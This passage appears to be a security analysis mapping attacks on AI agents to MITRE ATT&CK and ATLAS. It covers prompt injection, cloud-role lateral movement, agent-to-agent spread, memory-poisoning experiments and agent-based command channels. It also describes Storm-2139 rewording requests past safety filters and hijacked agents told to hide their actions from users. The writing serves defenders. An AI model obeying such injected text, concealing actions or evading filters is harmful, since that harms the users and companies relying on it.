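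Such a foothold still fits ATT&CK's definition of *Initial Access*, which covers both footholds that allow continued access and those whose use is limited, for example because a password changes.

### Initial access, execution or social engineering?

ATLAS and ATT&CK define Initial Access differently. In ATLAS, the attacker is trying to gain access to the AI system. Prompt injection fits this well, because an outsider who could only send text to the agent can now make it act. In ATT&CK, the attacker is trying to get into the victim's network, so whether prompt injection counts depends on what the agent can reach. Misleading a public chatbot that has no tools does not get anyone into a network, but if the agent can query an internal database, the outsider gains some access to a closed system, though only through the agent.

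The main rival view is that prompt injection is execution. Tech Jacks Solutions, a security news site, maps it to ATT&CK's Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059), with the agent as the interpreter and the attacker's text as the script. ATT&CK's Phishing technique then covers the delivery. MITRE also treats the injection as execution in ATLAS. *MITRE ATLASとは何か?* (2025), Trend Micro's Japanese guide to the April 2025 release, already lists AML.T0051 under Execution.

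ATT&CK already separates delivery from execution. Emailing a malicious attachment is Phishing, but the attacker usually relies on User Execution to get the file opened. The distinction is useful for agents too, because text may sit for weeks before a model reads it. A mail filter can act when the text arrives, while a limit on the agent's tools takes effect when the model responds.

But a language model is a poor match for T1059. Python runs a script as written, whereas a model may refuse or do something the attacker did not ask for. MITRE defines Execution in ATLAS as running code the attacker controls, and a sentence in an email is code only in a loose sense. If the injection is labeled T1059 and the agent then runs a shell command, both steps have the same label, and the mapping no longer shows where the attack moved from the model to the operating system.

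Prompt injection can also resemble social engineering, with the agent in place of a gullible employee. Researchers used a pretext to attack Claude Code Action. MITRE's list of common jailbreak strategies includes role play and claims that the model must comply to finish the user's task. Zenity argues that agents lack human intuition and skepticism. A sensible precaution is therefore to require a second person's approval for risky actions.

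Prompt injection is only partly like social engineering. MITRE notes that algorithms can also find jailbreaks by optimising a string of tokens, which can be nonsense that would not persuade an employee. A company can also restrict an agent much more tightly than a member of staff. Social engineering is a method of attack, not an aim, so an attack that uses it can still belong under the Initial Access tactic, where ATT&CK lists Phishing.

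If an attacker first gets in by placing the injected text, the best mapping records that step as Initial Access and the model's response to the text as Execution. If an analyst records only AML.T0051 (LLM Prompt Injection), the report will have no entry point. The same is true if the analyst maps a poisoned record or tool only to Persistence.

Direct injection is harder to split, because the attacker sends the text and gets the response in one exchange. If the attacker is an ordinary user of a public chatbot, ATLAS's AI Model Access tactic describes how they reached the model. It seems reasonable to call this Initial Access only once the injection gives them something users are not supposed to have. Teams that also use ATT&CK v20's prompt-injection entry should check its tactic, which may differ from the one in ATLAS.

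### Success rates and repeated tries

Success rates for prompt injection come from tests, such as those AI developers report in system cards (documents on a model's abilities and safety). These rates mean little unless the reader knows what the testers did.

Testers might count every time the model requests the wrong tool call, or only cases in which the stolen data leaves the company. They might also paste the malicious text directly into the context window. In the earlier example, that test would give a success rate of 5%, although the attack works in only 1% of sessions.

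A rate for the model alone helps buyers compare models, but a company needs to know how its whole agent performs with its filters and confirmation steps switched on.

Testers also have to decide how many attempts to allow and whether the attacker may change the text between them. A fixed list of texts can make an agent look safer than it is. MITRE notes that attackers revise jailbreak prompts until they succeed and that model providers keep updating their guardrails in response. A low attack success rate on an old list may show only that the provider has guarded against those texts.

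A low success rate per try gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1% per try, that chance is about 50% after 69 tries, 63% after 100 and 95% after 299. Cutting the rate to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 tries to just under 10%, but over 1,000 tries it is again about 63%.

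Real tries are not independent, and the same average of 1% can mean very different risks:

| How the 1% average comes about | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries |
|---|---|
| Every try has an independent 1% chance | 63% |
| Half of all agents always block the attack; the other half fail 2% of the time, and the attacker keeps trying one agent | 43% |
| One text in 100 always works and the rest never do; the attacker picks one at random and repeats it | 1% |
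| One text in 100 always works and the rest never do; the attacker tries all 100 | 100% |

Repeating a failed injection often achieves less than the formula suggests, because whatever stopped it, such as a filter, is probably still there. Failed attempts may also alert the defender. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula suggests.

Limiting the number of requests from each user (AML.M0004) makes this kind of learning slower and more expensive. But MITRE warns that attackers may spread requests over several accounts, and that limits may not help against attacks that need few requests or use an offline model. An attacker who has practised on a copy of the model may need only one try against the real agent.

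The outcomes of attempts against different companies are also correlated. If 100 companies use the same support product with similar settings, injected text that works on one will probably work on many of the others, so an attacker might fail against all of them for months and then succeed against dozens in a day.

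## Lateral movement through cloud accounts and between agents

An attacker who controls the support agent, or holds a copy of its credentials, can do only what the agent's identity allows. To do more, the attacker has to take over another system or account, which security teams call lateral movement. Both catalogues list it as a tactic, but their definitions cover different targets.

### What counts as lateral movement

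ATT&CK's Lateral Movement tactic (TA0008) covers ways to enter and control remote systems on a network. MITRE notes that attackers often pass through several systems and accounts before they reach their target, and that using real credentials and built-in administration tools may be stealthier than installing their own tools.

The ATLAS tactic Lateral Movement (AML.TA0015), which dates from 27 October 2025, covers movement through the victim's AI environment. MITRE says an attacker might go next to model registries (stores of trained models), experiment trackers, vector databases, notebooks or training pipelines. It also calls agents valuable targets because of their permissions.

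An attacker who goes from a hijacked agent to a payroll server has moved laterally in ATT&CK's sense, but has arguably left the environment that ATLAS describes. Moving from one agent to another inside the same program may not involve a remote system. The ATLAS definition fits that case better because it includes other "components" as well as other systems.

ATLAS has three techniques and four sub-techniques under this tactic:

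| ATLAS entry | Linked ATT&CK technique | Does ATT&CK list it under Lateral Movement? |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing (AML.T0052) | T1566 | No |
| Spearphishing via Social Engineering LLM (AML.T0052.000) | None | – |
| Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (AML.T0052.001) | None | – |
| AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | None | – |
| Use Alternate Authentication Material (AML.T0091) | T1550 | Yes |
| Application Access Token (AML.T0091.000) | T1550.001 | Yes |
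| Web Session Cookie (AML.T0091.001) | T1550.004 | Yes |

ATT&CK listed nine techniques and 14 sub-techniques under Lateral Movement in v19. They include everyday methods that ATLAS leaves out of this tactic, such as logging in to another machine over remote desktop or SSH (both under T1021).

The link from Phishing in ATLAS to ATT&CK can mislead an analyst. If an intruder uses one employee's mailbox to deceive another, the attack is Phishing under Lateral Movement in ATLAS, but the link leads to an ATT&CK technique for getting in from outside. The correct ATT&CK match is Internal Spearphishing (T1534).

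AI Agent Tool Invocation is the only one of the seven techniques that requires the victim to have an agent. MITRE also lists it under Execution and Privilege Escalation, so a mapping that gives only the identifier does not show whether the agent ran a routine tool or let the attacker reach another system or account. Analysts should record the tactic as well.

### A hypothetical agent in a cloud account

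In a hypothetical example, a support agent runs on a virtual machine in a company's cloud account, under a role that can read the customer database and list the account's services. The role can also take on a second role in the finance team's separate cloud account, because a developer wanted the agent to answer questions about invoices. An attacker's ticket has led the agent to fetch its role's temporary credentials and send them out.

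| Step | ATT&CK technique | Tactic | Would it look the same without a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent fetches its role's credentials | Cloud Instance Metadata API (T1552.005) | Credential Access | In the cloud, yes; in the agent's own records, no |
| The attacker uses them from another computer | Application Access Token (T1550.001), with Cloud Accounts (T1078.004) | Lateral Movement, for T1550.001 | Yes |
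| The attacker lists the account's services | Cloud Service Discovery (T1526) | Discovery | Yes |
| The attacker takes on the finance role | Application Access Token (T1550.001) | Lateral Movement | Yes |
| The attacker copies the finance team's files | Data from Cloud Storage (T1530) | Collection | Yes |

A cloud machine gets its credentials from a metadata service at an internal address that normally only programs on that machine can reach, so the attacker needs one of those programs to request them. Here the agent makes the request, but a flaw in an ordinary web application could produce the same one. Only the agent's records would show that a ticket caused it.

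After that, the attacker no longer needs the agent. The cloud provider sees requests with valid credentials from an unfamiliar address, as it would if someone had stolen the credentials from a conventional server. Closing the agent's session does not stop the attacker, because the credentials keep working until they expire or someone revokes them.

The attacker moves laterally by taking on the finance role, because they then act under a different identity in a different account. Listing the services doesn't count as movement, since it only uses permissions the attacker already has. The provider issues new temporary credentials for the role. The attacker didn't steal these, but T1550.001 also covers requesting a short-lived token with another account's permissions.

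MITRE restricts the Cloud Services technique (T1021.007) to accounts that are synchronised with, or federated to, user identities in the company's on-premises systems. It would cover an employee's office login that also opens the cloud console, but it doesn't fit this step because the support agent's role exists only in the cloud.

The attack can move between accounts only if the agent's role has permission to request the finance role and the finance role accepts requests from the support account. Either account's team could have stopped the attack by removing its own setting, without knowing anything about prompt injection.

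The table would change if the attacker had the agent carry out each step through its tools instead of taking the credentials. The requests would then come from the agent's usual address. An analyst could still use the same ATT&CK identifiers for listing services and copying files, but would need AI Agent Tool Invocation to explain who was making the requests. Such an attack may be harder to spot, but it is also harder to carry out, because the model has to follow the attacker's instructions at every step and the agent needs suitable tools.

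### Default permissions on managed platforms

Whether a real attack gets as far as the hypothetical one depends on what the agent's role allows. On managed platforms, where a cloud provider hosts the agent, the provider often sets up that role automatically. A company that accepts the defaults may never have decided what its agent can reach. Researchers have tested the defaults on Google's and Amazon's platforms and found related flaws in Microsoft's agent services.

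**Google Vertex AI.** Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes how researchers at Palo Alto Networks deployed their own agent on Agent Engine, Google's hosting service for agents. They gave it a tool that requested credentials from the metadata service whenever anyone called the agent. The response contained an access token for a "service agent", Google's term for an account it manages so that one of its services can use a customer's resources.

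The token let the researchers read the data in every storage bucket in the customer's project. They also used it to download container images (packaged software) from private Google repositories that ordinary customer accounts could not open. In a Google-managed project they found deployment files, one of which named another restricted bucket. They tried to open that bucket with the token but could not.

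The agent's default settings also allowed tokens to cover Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not narrow this range. But a token cannot open anyone's mail or files without a matching permission, which Google does not grant by default. Unit 42 calls this an effective boundary but still objects to the broad settings.

The researchers wrote the malicious agent themselves, so the test shows how much a compromised agent could reach, not how easily an outsider could compromise one. A real attacker would first have to get a malicious agent deployed or get a legitimate one to reveal its token. The OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026), an AI-generated summary dated 31 March, says the permissions allowed attackers to hijack agents, which the test did not show.

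In response, Google explained in its documentation how Vertex AI uses these accounts and recommended that customers replace the default account with their own, giving it only the permissions the agent needs. Google also changed the deployment process, so the researchers' code may no longer work. VPN Central's *Vertex AI Agent Engine default permissions exposed a path* reports that the setup guide now recommends a separate identity for each agent, which lets a company grant or deny access to each agent separately.

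XM Cyber, another security company, found two further ways to take over service agents, one in Agent Engine and one in Ray on Vertex AI, a service for distributed computing. In both attacks, the attacker starts as a user with minimal permissions in the customer's project. Google replied that the services were "working as intended", and XM Cyber reported that the configuration was still the default.

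**Amazon Bedrock AgentCore.** Amazon offers a starter toolkit that deploys an agent with one command and creates a role for it. Unit 42 examined that role and found that many of its permissions applied to every resource of a given type in the account, instead of to the agent's own resources. It called the result "Agent God Mode". An attacker who controlled one agent could:

- read or alter the stored memory of any other agent in the account;
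- download any container image in the account's registry, including images unrelated to agents;
- run code in any code interpreter, which acts under its own role and may have more permissions than the agent;
- start any other agent.

To reach another agent's memory, the attacker needs its identifier, which is hard to guess. The researchers downloaded another agent's image and found the identifier in a file inside it. Permission to download software packages looks minor, but here it removed the only obstacle to using a more serious permission, access to other agents' memory.

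Unit 42 shows the image download and the recovered identifier. For altering memories and starting other agents, it relies mainly on the text of the permissions. That text is good evidence that Amazon's cloud would accept the requests, but it does not show what the second agent would do with a poisoned memory.

Unit 42 reported the problem to Amazon in November 2025. Amazon added a warning that the default roles are for development and testing, and said customers should never use them in production. Torkura (2026), in *AgentCore or AgentSore*, carried out the attack and wrote in June that the toolkit still shipped with the broad role.

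Amazon did tighten another default. In an earlier article, Unit 42 found that AgentCore's metadata service did not require programs to get a session token before requesting anything else, so a tool that only fetches web addresses might have been enough to get the credentials. A test on the personal blog haitmg.pl found that requests without a token failed, and the blog says new agents have required the token by default since 14 February 2026. This protects against attacks through simple fetching tools, but code running inside the agent can still request a token and then the credentials.

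An intruder can also exploit AgentCore without touching an agent. According to Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role*, a guide to a detection rule, someone with permission to create AgentCore resources and attach roles to them can choose a powerful role and then run code under it. This attack does not depend on a model's behavior, so ATT&CK describes it fully.

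**Microsoft's agent services.** The best-documented case at Microsoft involves a role for people who manage agents, not the permissions of a newly deployed agent. Microsoft's identity service, Entra, has a feature called Agent ID that gives AI agents their own identities. According to ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026), the Agent ID Administrator role was meant to manage only those identities. Researchers at the security company Silverfort found that it could also modify other service principals, the accounts that ordinary applications use. If one of those accounts had high privileges, an attacker with the role might take over an organization's whole Entra environment.

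Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft had patched it in all its clouds by 9 April, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft Entra ID’s New AI Agent Roles Could Be Abused*. Holders of the administrator role can no longer make anyone the owner of a non-agent account. Attackers already needed that role to exploit the flaw, so they could use it to move from a limited administrative account to a powerful one, but not to break in from outside.

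Microsoft has also fixed a flaw in agents that customers publish from Azure AI Foundry, its platform for building agents. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-35435* says the flaw let an unauthorised attacker gain privileges through the network, and rates its severity 8.6 out of 10. There were no known attacks exploiting it.

Microsoft treated its two problems as defects and fixed them, which protected customers even if they did nothing. Google and Amazon left more of the work to the customer, although quick prototypes often end up in production and a warning in the documentation helps only the people who read it. They have some reason to do this, because a narrow default role can make a first project fail for reasons a beginner won't understand, and the provider cannot know which database an agent will need. But Amazon's toolkit creates the agent's memory store and image itself, so it could limit the role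 to those without asking the customer anything.

In all of these tests, most of what the attacker gained came from the permissions, not the model. A conventional program with the same role could have read the same buckets and downloaded the same images. The exceptions are altering an agent's memory and starting another agent with a chosen input, which help an attacker because a model will act on the text.

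### From one agent to another

An attacker can take over a second agent without stealing a credential. The first agent only has to pass on instructions that the second one follows. The second agent then acts for the attacker under its own identity and with its own permissions.

Agents can pass text to each other through shared memory, emails or documents. A note one agent saves to shared memory may later appear in another's context window. One agent may also delegate a task to another, much as it would call a tool. For example, a company's support agent might summarise each complaint and send the refund cases to a billing agent that can make payments. If a summary includes an instruction from an attacker's ticket, the billing agent receives that instruction from the support agent, and a filter that checks only incoming tickets will not check the summary.

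| Route | ATLAS entry | Closest ATT&CK technique in v19 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | Context poisoning through memory (AML.T0080.000), under Persistence | Taint Shared Content (T1080) |
| Emails and documents | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), under Lateral Movement | Internal Spearphishing (T1534) |
| Delegated tasks | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), under Lateral Movement | None close |

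The ATT&CK techniques resemble these routes but do not fully describe them. Taint Shared Content involves malicious programs, scripts or exploit code in files that a user opens, whereas a poisoned memory may contain only a sentence. Internal Spearphishing deceives a person at the same organisation, and none of the Lateral Movement techniques in v19 mentions an agent. The "AI-focused" techniques that MITRE announced for v20 may have changed this, so they are worth checking before mapping such an attack.

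ATLAS includes a demonstration of the email route (AML.CS0066). Researchers sent a message with hidden instructions to an inbox connected to ChatGPT. When the user later asked ChatGPT to summarize the inbox, it followed the instructions by collecting email addresses from the mailbox and sending copies of the malicious text to those contacts in new emails or documents. MITRE records the last step as AI Agent Tool Invocation under Lateral Movement.

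That classification slightly overstates the evidence. MITRE writes that the attack could spread if another agent processed the text, but the case study only shows the first agent sending copies, not a second agent acting on them. Until a second agent does, the emails give the attacker no further control, so "attempted lateral movement" would be more accurate.

Whether such text keeps spreading depends partly on how many contacts have agents that read their email. Suppose a hijacked agent sends it to 200 contacts, 10% of them have an agent that reads it, and 2% of those agents follow it. Each hijacked agent then produces 200 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.4 new ones on average, so the chain dies out after reaching about 1.7 agents in total, counting the first. If half the contacts had such agents and the 2% rate stayed the same, the average would be 2, and the number of newly hijacked agents would double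 each round until the text ran out of new targets.

Delegation may be the more serious route inside a company, because an agent can hand a task to another agent that has the permissions the attacker wants. ServiceNow, a business software company, lets agents discover one another. A researcher named Costello found that attackers could trick these agents into "recruiting more powerful AI agents" for a malicious task, according to an article on the website of the AI company Runloop. Costello called it nearly a textbook case of lateral movement risk. AgentCore's default role would likewise let an agent meant for harmless tasks start one with higher privileges.

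An attacker who controls an agent can sometimes do more than the agent's own permissions allow. If the support agent cannot make payments but can send payment requests to the billing agent, an attacker can use it to make a payment whenever the billing agent carries out the request. One remedy is for the billing agent's software to check the permissions of whoever started the task, as well as those of the agent that passed it on. A customer who isn't allowed to make payments then couldn't trigger one by opening a support ticket.

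ATLAS had no technique for movement between agents in its July 2026 release, and there is a good case for adding one. AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) covers every tool call an attacker causes, from a database search to the takeover of a second agent. Both require defenders to find out what data left, but a takeover also requires them to examine the second agent's context, memory and permissions, and then any agents it contacted. However, a new technique would overlap with the existing ones on poisoned memory and tool use, and ATLAS already has several entries that are hard to tell apart. A sub-technique of AML.T0053 for calls that reach another agent would cause less confusion, though it would leave attacks through shared memory under Persistence.

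### From stolen cloud credentials to AI services

Attackers also go in the opposite direction, using stolen cloud credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. Security companies call this LLMjacking. The credentials may come from a leaked file or a hacked server. The victim needs only an account with access to a model, not an agent.

In one ATLAS incident (AML.CS0057), a group known as Storm-2139 collected Microsoft customers' credentials that were exposed in public sources and used them to access the Azure OpenAI Service. The group built its own software for sending requests and sold the stolen access to other people through a relay server. When the safety filters blocked a request, the group reworded it, for example by describing a celebrity instead of naming them. The buyers generated abusive images, including sexual images of real people without their consent, and the owners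 of the stolen accounts lost money.

The group's attack is almost entirely conventional crime until it starts working around the filters. MITRE maps the use of the credentials to Valid Accounts (AML.T0012) under Initial Access, and the rewording to LLM Jailbreak. It reasonably lists no Lateral Movement step, since the group came from outside and had no earlier foothold. If an intruder had taken the same credentials from a server they had already hacked, the login would count as Lateral Movement, under Application Access Token in both catalogues. ATT&CK's Cloud Service Hijacking (T1496.004) covers the misuse that follows the login.

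Where an attacker can go next depends on the kind of credential they steal. In the Claude Code Action case, the researchers obtained a key for Anthropic's API. An attacker could have used that key to run models at the owner's expense, but not to create machines or read storage in the owner's cloud account. With the temporary credentials in the hypothetical example, an attacker might be able to run models as well as use the cloud account, if the agent's role also had permission to call a hosted model.

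An attacker can do more with access to an agent than with access to a model alone. MITRE notes that an attacker with a stolen browser cookie may be able to change an agent's configuration or use its tools to get private data. An intruder who starts with an ordinary stolen login can therefore end up instructing an agent.

In a test of Lenovo's customer-service chatbot, Lena (AML.CS0060), researchers used the public chat window to make Lena produce a reply containing a hidden script, then asked for a human. When the support worker opened the conversation, the script ran in the worker's browser and sent the session cookie to the researchers' server. The researchers could then have used the cookie to access Lenovo's support platform as that worker, though MITRE describes this lateral movement only as a possibility. It would not have required any further use of the chatbot, and changing how Lena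 responds to prompts would not have invalidated the stolen cookie.

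## Persistence and remote control

An attacker who has reached the finance team's account can still lose access when somebody restarts a server or replaces an old key. Persistence techniques maintain access through such interruptions. An attacker who came in through an agent can leave footholds in both the agent and the surrounding cloud account. ATLAS describes the footholds in the agent, and ATT&CK describes those in the account. The two kinds survive different interruptions, so a measure that removes one may leave the other in place.

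### Footholds in the agent

| Foothold | Where the attacker leaves it | What reactivates it | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memory (AML.T0080.000) | The agent's memory store | A later session that loads the entry | Delete the entry and any copies |
| Poisoned thread (AML.T0080.001) | The history of one conversation | The next message in that conversation | Abandon the thread or delete the text |
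| Changed configuration (AML.T0081) | Settings files, the system prompt or the list of knowledge sources | Any agent that starts with those settings | Restore a trusted copy |
| Poisoned tool (AML.T0110) | An installed package or a connected remote service | A call to the tool or, for a poisoned description, any session that loads it | Uninstall or disconnect it everywhere |

An attacker usually gets an instruction into an agent's memory indirectly. *Zombie Agents* (2026) describes how the agent's routine memory update saves it. The update processes the session transcript, including any web page the attacker controlled, and saves parts of it. Some agents keep recent text in a rolling buffer, where newer text would normally push the instruction out unless the agent wrote it down again. Others index the text in a searchable database, where the instruction can stay until somebody deletes it.

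Restarting the agent does not remove a malicious entry from its memory, because memory is designed to persist between sessions. Changing passwords does not remove it either. A new model version will still read the entry, though it may be less likely to follow it.

A poisoned thread lasts only as long as people keep using the conversation, but they may not notice the poisoning. MITRE notes that attackers with access to a user's chat history can edit or delete messages to hide lasting changes (AML.T0092). Many chat programs also load the history only when the user opens a conversation, so an injected prompt may not appear on screen.

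When an attacker changes an agent's settings, the change affects every agent that shares them. Restarting an agent may put the change into effect, since programs often read their settings when they start. But if the settings file is inside a container, redeploying the agent from a clean image restores the original. Replacing the model doesn't undo the attack if the attacker has switched off a confirmation step that ordinary software enforces. If the attacker added a sentence to the system prompt, the new model could in principle ignore it, but developers train models to follow system prompts.

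Poisoned tool code also works with any model. Removing the tool from a public registry protects only people who have not yet installed it, because installed copies can stay poisoned.

### Footholds in the cloud account

| Foothold | Where the attacker leaves it | What reactivates it | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added credentials (T1098.001) | On an existing user, application or machine | The attacker logs in with them | Delete them and block any temporary tokens |
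| Added roles (T1098.003) | In the permissions of an account the attacker controls | The attacker uses that account | Take the roles away |
| New account (T1136.003) | In the company's identity service | The attacker logs in | Delete the account and whatever it created |
| Altered image (T1525) | In the company's own image registry | The next deployment from that image | Rebuild the image and replace machines that run it |
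| Triggered function (T1648 with T1546) | In the provider's service for running small programs on demand | An event, such as the creation of a user | Delete the function and its trigger |

None of these depends on a model, so upgrading the agent has no effect on them. They do depend on permissions, and an attacker must already have enough of them to create or change accounts (MITRE, *Account Manipulation*, 2017).

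Attackers add credentials to an account so that they can keep their access after its password changes. MITRE's *Account Manipulation* entry lists several examples. In Microsoft's Entra, an "app password" for older devices bypasses multi-factor authentication and may keep working after the user's main password changes. On Amazon's cloud, an attacker can use an account's keys to request temporary credentials, which may remain valid until they expire even if the company deactivates the original keys. An attacker who adds an SSH key to a virtual machine no longer needs the stolen cloud account to get into that machine.

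An added role can also undermine password changes because an account with enough permissions can reset other administrators' passwords, according to AWS's *Account Manipulation*, Amazon's version of the ATT&CK entry. Attackers often combine added roles with new accounts. The extortion group LAPSUS$ created accounts in its victims' cloud systems and made them global administrators, according to MITRE's *Account Manipulation* (2020). Some attackers want less access. MITRE's *Create Account* (2020) warns that an account with access to only one service may be harder to detect.

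Replacing a machine normally removes any malware on it, but not if the replacement starts from an altered image. MITRE's *Implant Internal Image* (2019) explains that such an image can give an attacker lasting access if the company's deployment software always uses the latest image. Conventional countermeasures apply, such as checking images for changes and accepting only signed ones.

An attacker can use triggered functions to keep access while a company responds to an intrusion. In an example from MITRE's *Serverless Execution* (2022), the attacker writes a function that adds credentials to a user account and sets the function to run whenever somebody creates a new account. If the company creates a new administrator account to deal with the intrusion, the attacker gets credentials for that account too. MITRE lists this technique only under Execution, so an analyst also needs *Event Triggered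 Execution* (2020) to record that the attacker has persistent access. Elastic's *AWS Lambda Event Source Mapping Creation*, a guide to a detection rule for such triggers, uses both identifiers.

Real attackers have used some of these cloud techniques. For example, APT29, a Russian espionage group, added credentials to applications during the SolarWinds compromise. The evidence for other techniques is thinner than ATT&CK's rule about observed behaviour might suggest. In October 2025, MITRE's entry on altered images listed no group or malware that had used the technique, and its entry on serverless functions listed only Pacu, a tool for testing the security of Amazon cloud accounts.

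### How often a planted memory fires

For agents, the most detailed evidence comes from experiments on memory. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides memory poisoning into three stages. First, the memory system must store the attacker's meaning, though not necessarily the exact words. Then a later task must bring the entry back into the context window, and finally the model must act on it.

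*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,240 test cases on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the same model. In each case, the agent did a task that involved a document, email or other text containing a malicious instruction. The researchers checked whether the agent's memory contained the instruction, then opened a new session and asked a related question.

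OpenClaw stored the instruction in 34% of cases on average, and in 17% of those it followed the instruction in the later session. For Hermes the figures were 67% and 65%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack, then averaging the results with all types counted equally, gives overall success rates of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

Since both systems ran the same model, the gap must come from how they handle memory. Hermes saves more of what it reads and puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool. Remembering more readily makes an agent more useful on long projects but also easier to poison.

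The malicious text can state a false fact instead of giving an instruction. For example, a document might describe re-entering Wi-Fi credentials on a certain website as standard procedure. OpenClaw stored such facts in 8% of cases and Hermes in 65%. Dash and colleagues tried four prompt-injection defences. The best detected 84% of the attacks with obvious signs, such as explicit commands to remember something, but only 43% of the subtler ones. Adapting that defence to memory attacks did not help.

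The tests used only one model. In the email, Slack and web page tests, the agents received the text in a block labelled as untrusted instead of fetching it with a tool. The label may have made the agents more cautious than they would be in normal use.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed the planted text for longer. They added it to a single tool result, usually in the first session, and then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack. Each task had a new context window but used the same memory. The benchmark has 155 such sequences. The table shows results for the 93 that stayed within one of these areas, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the model and five different memory systems:

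| Memory system | Memory stored the text | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later sessions in which the agent acted on it | The same, with tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

Storing the text usually worked. Graphiti almost always stored it but often failed to retrieve it, because its searches return short facts about how things are related instead of the full record. Even when the text was retrieved, the agent acted on it only about a quarter of the time, and less often with Mem0.

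For the last column, a second model rewrote the text over several rounds of feedback from trial runs with each memory system. The tuned text had more effect in later sessions than in the session where it arrived. With Mem0, for example, the agent acted on it immediately in 10% of runs but in 21% of later sessions. An agent that seems to have ignored an injection may still have stored it, and a test that ends with the first session will not detect the later effects.

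These rates probably overstate the risk for an agent that has been in use for a while, because its memory contains more competing entries. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations and mixed tasks from all four areas, the agent acted on the text in at most 5% of later sessions, and never with Letta. But with Memora, which had the highest rate, the agent still acted on it at least once in 45% of runs, which may be enough for an attacker who needs only one payment or password.

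The text also spread within the memory. An agent that follows a planted instruction may save a record of doing so, and that record can carry the instruction into later sessions. With A-MEM and tuned text, 63% of the sessions that retrieved the text got at least one later copy, and 13% got only later copies. Deleting the original entry is therefore not enough, and a search for the original sentence can miss copies that use different words. If nobody knows where an entry came from, restoring a backup from before the attack may be safer than picking out bad entries, though the agent will lose anything useful it has learned since.

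The experiment also offers some evidence that upgrading an agent's model is a poor substitute for cleaning its memory. Text tuned against GPT-5.6-Luna also worked on three other models, including ones from DeepSeek and the GLM family. However, each test started with an empty memory, so none covered a company changing the model in an agent whose memory was already poisoned.

Commercial assistants are vulnerable as well. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) planted false memories about users in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that these could affect later behaviour, including tool use. Defences that relied on extra instructions to the model worked inconsistently. Dash and colleagues also refer to real-world incidents involving Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, but in July 2026 MITRE still graded memory poisoning as Demonstrated, not Realized.

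### SesameOp and commands through an AI service

Most intruders also want to send new commands to the systems they control and get results back. Both catalogues call this Command and Control. Traditional malware contacts a server that the attacker runs, which a defender can find and block. Hiding the traffic in a popular service makes this harder, because blocking the service would also disrupt legitimate work.

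Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes malware that used OpenAI in this way. Microsoft's investigators found it in July 2025 in the network of an organisation where the attackers had been present for several months, apparently to spy. It relayed messages through the Assistants API, a service for building custom agents:

1. The malware connected to OpenAI with a key from its own configuration and looked for a record with the infected machine's name, creating one if necessary.
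2. It read the list of assistants in the account. The description field of an assistant told it either to wait or to collect a command.
3. It fetched the encrypted command, deleted the message and the assistant from the account, and ran the command on the infected machine.
4. It posted the encrypted result as a new message and created another assistant to tell the attackers that the result was ready.

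The attack did not use a language model. The attackers used the assistants only as labels for messages, and a review by the two companies found that the account had not used any of OpenAI's models. Zenity, which contributed the ATLAS case study (AML.CS0042), describes the attack as a misuse of "agent infrastructure" and "assistant logic", wording that makes it sound more dependent on AI than it was.

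ATLAS covers the method under AI Service API (AML.T0096), which SesameOp inspired. MITRE describes that technique as using an AI service on the victim's system, but SesameOp came with its own key, so the victim did not need to be an OpenAI customer. ATT&CK's older Web Service technique (T1102) fits just as well. Its sub-technique Bidirectional Communication (T1102.002) covers sending commands and results through a legitimate online service. An analyst could have used the same ATT&CK identifier if the attackers had used a file-sharing site instead of OpenAI.

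The malware also used a conventional method to persist. The attackers had altered several Visual Studio programs on the victim's machines to load malicious code. OpenAI disabled the key and the account, which cut off this channel but could not remove the code. The attackers could have switched to another service if they had a second way to reach the machines.

In June 2026, MITRE added a related technique to ATLAS, AI Service Web Interface (AML.T0114). The malware opens a public chatbot in a browser and asks it to fetch a page that the attacker controls. The chatbot's reply contains the attacker's commands. If the chatbot works without a login, the provider has no key or account to disable. T1102 also fits this method, but unlike in AML.T0096, an AI assistant helps deliver the commands. MITRE's platform labels suggest the opposite, since AML.T0114 has only the Enterprise label and AML.T0096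 has all three AI labels.

### The victim's agent as the channel

An attacker can also use the company's own agent, instead of malware, to receive and carry out commands. ATLAS calls this technique AI Agent (AML.T0108). The attacker first uses a prompt injection to make the agent check an outside source, such as a web page, for new instructions. The agent then carries them out with its own tools. To keep control in later sessions, the attacker can store the request to check that source in the agent's memory or configuration. The attacker may also tell the agent not to mention this to its user.

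An attacker who controls an agent remotely doesn't have to write every instruction in advance and can look at the results before deciding what to do next. An agent that can run shell commands is almost as useful to the attacker as ordinary malware, and there may be no malicious file for antivirus software to find.

The channel is less reliable than SesameOp, however, because an agent may refuse or misunderstand a command, whereas that malware ran whatever it received. The channel also stops working if the company blocks the agent from visiting unapproved websites. A support agent that only reads tickets and a customer database could still get new instructions through further tickets, but without a shell tool it would have few ways to carry them out.

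The agent uses the company's own account with the model provider, so disabling an attacker's AI account does not help. The company has to block the source of the commands and remove whatever makes the agent check for them.

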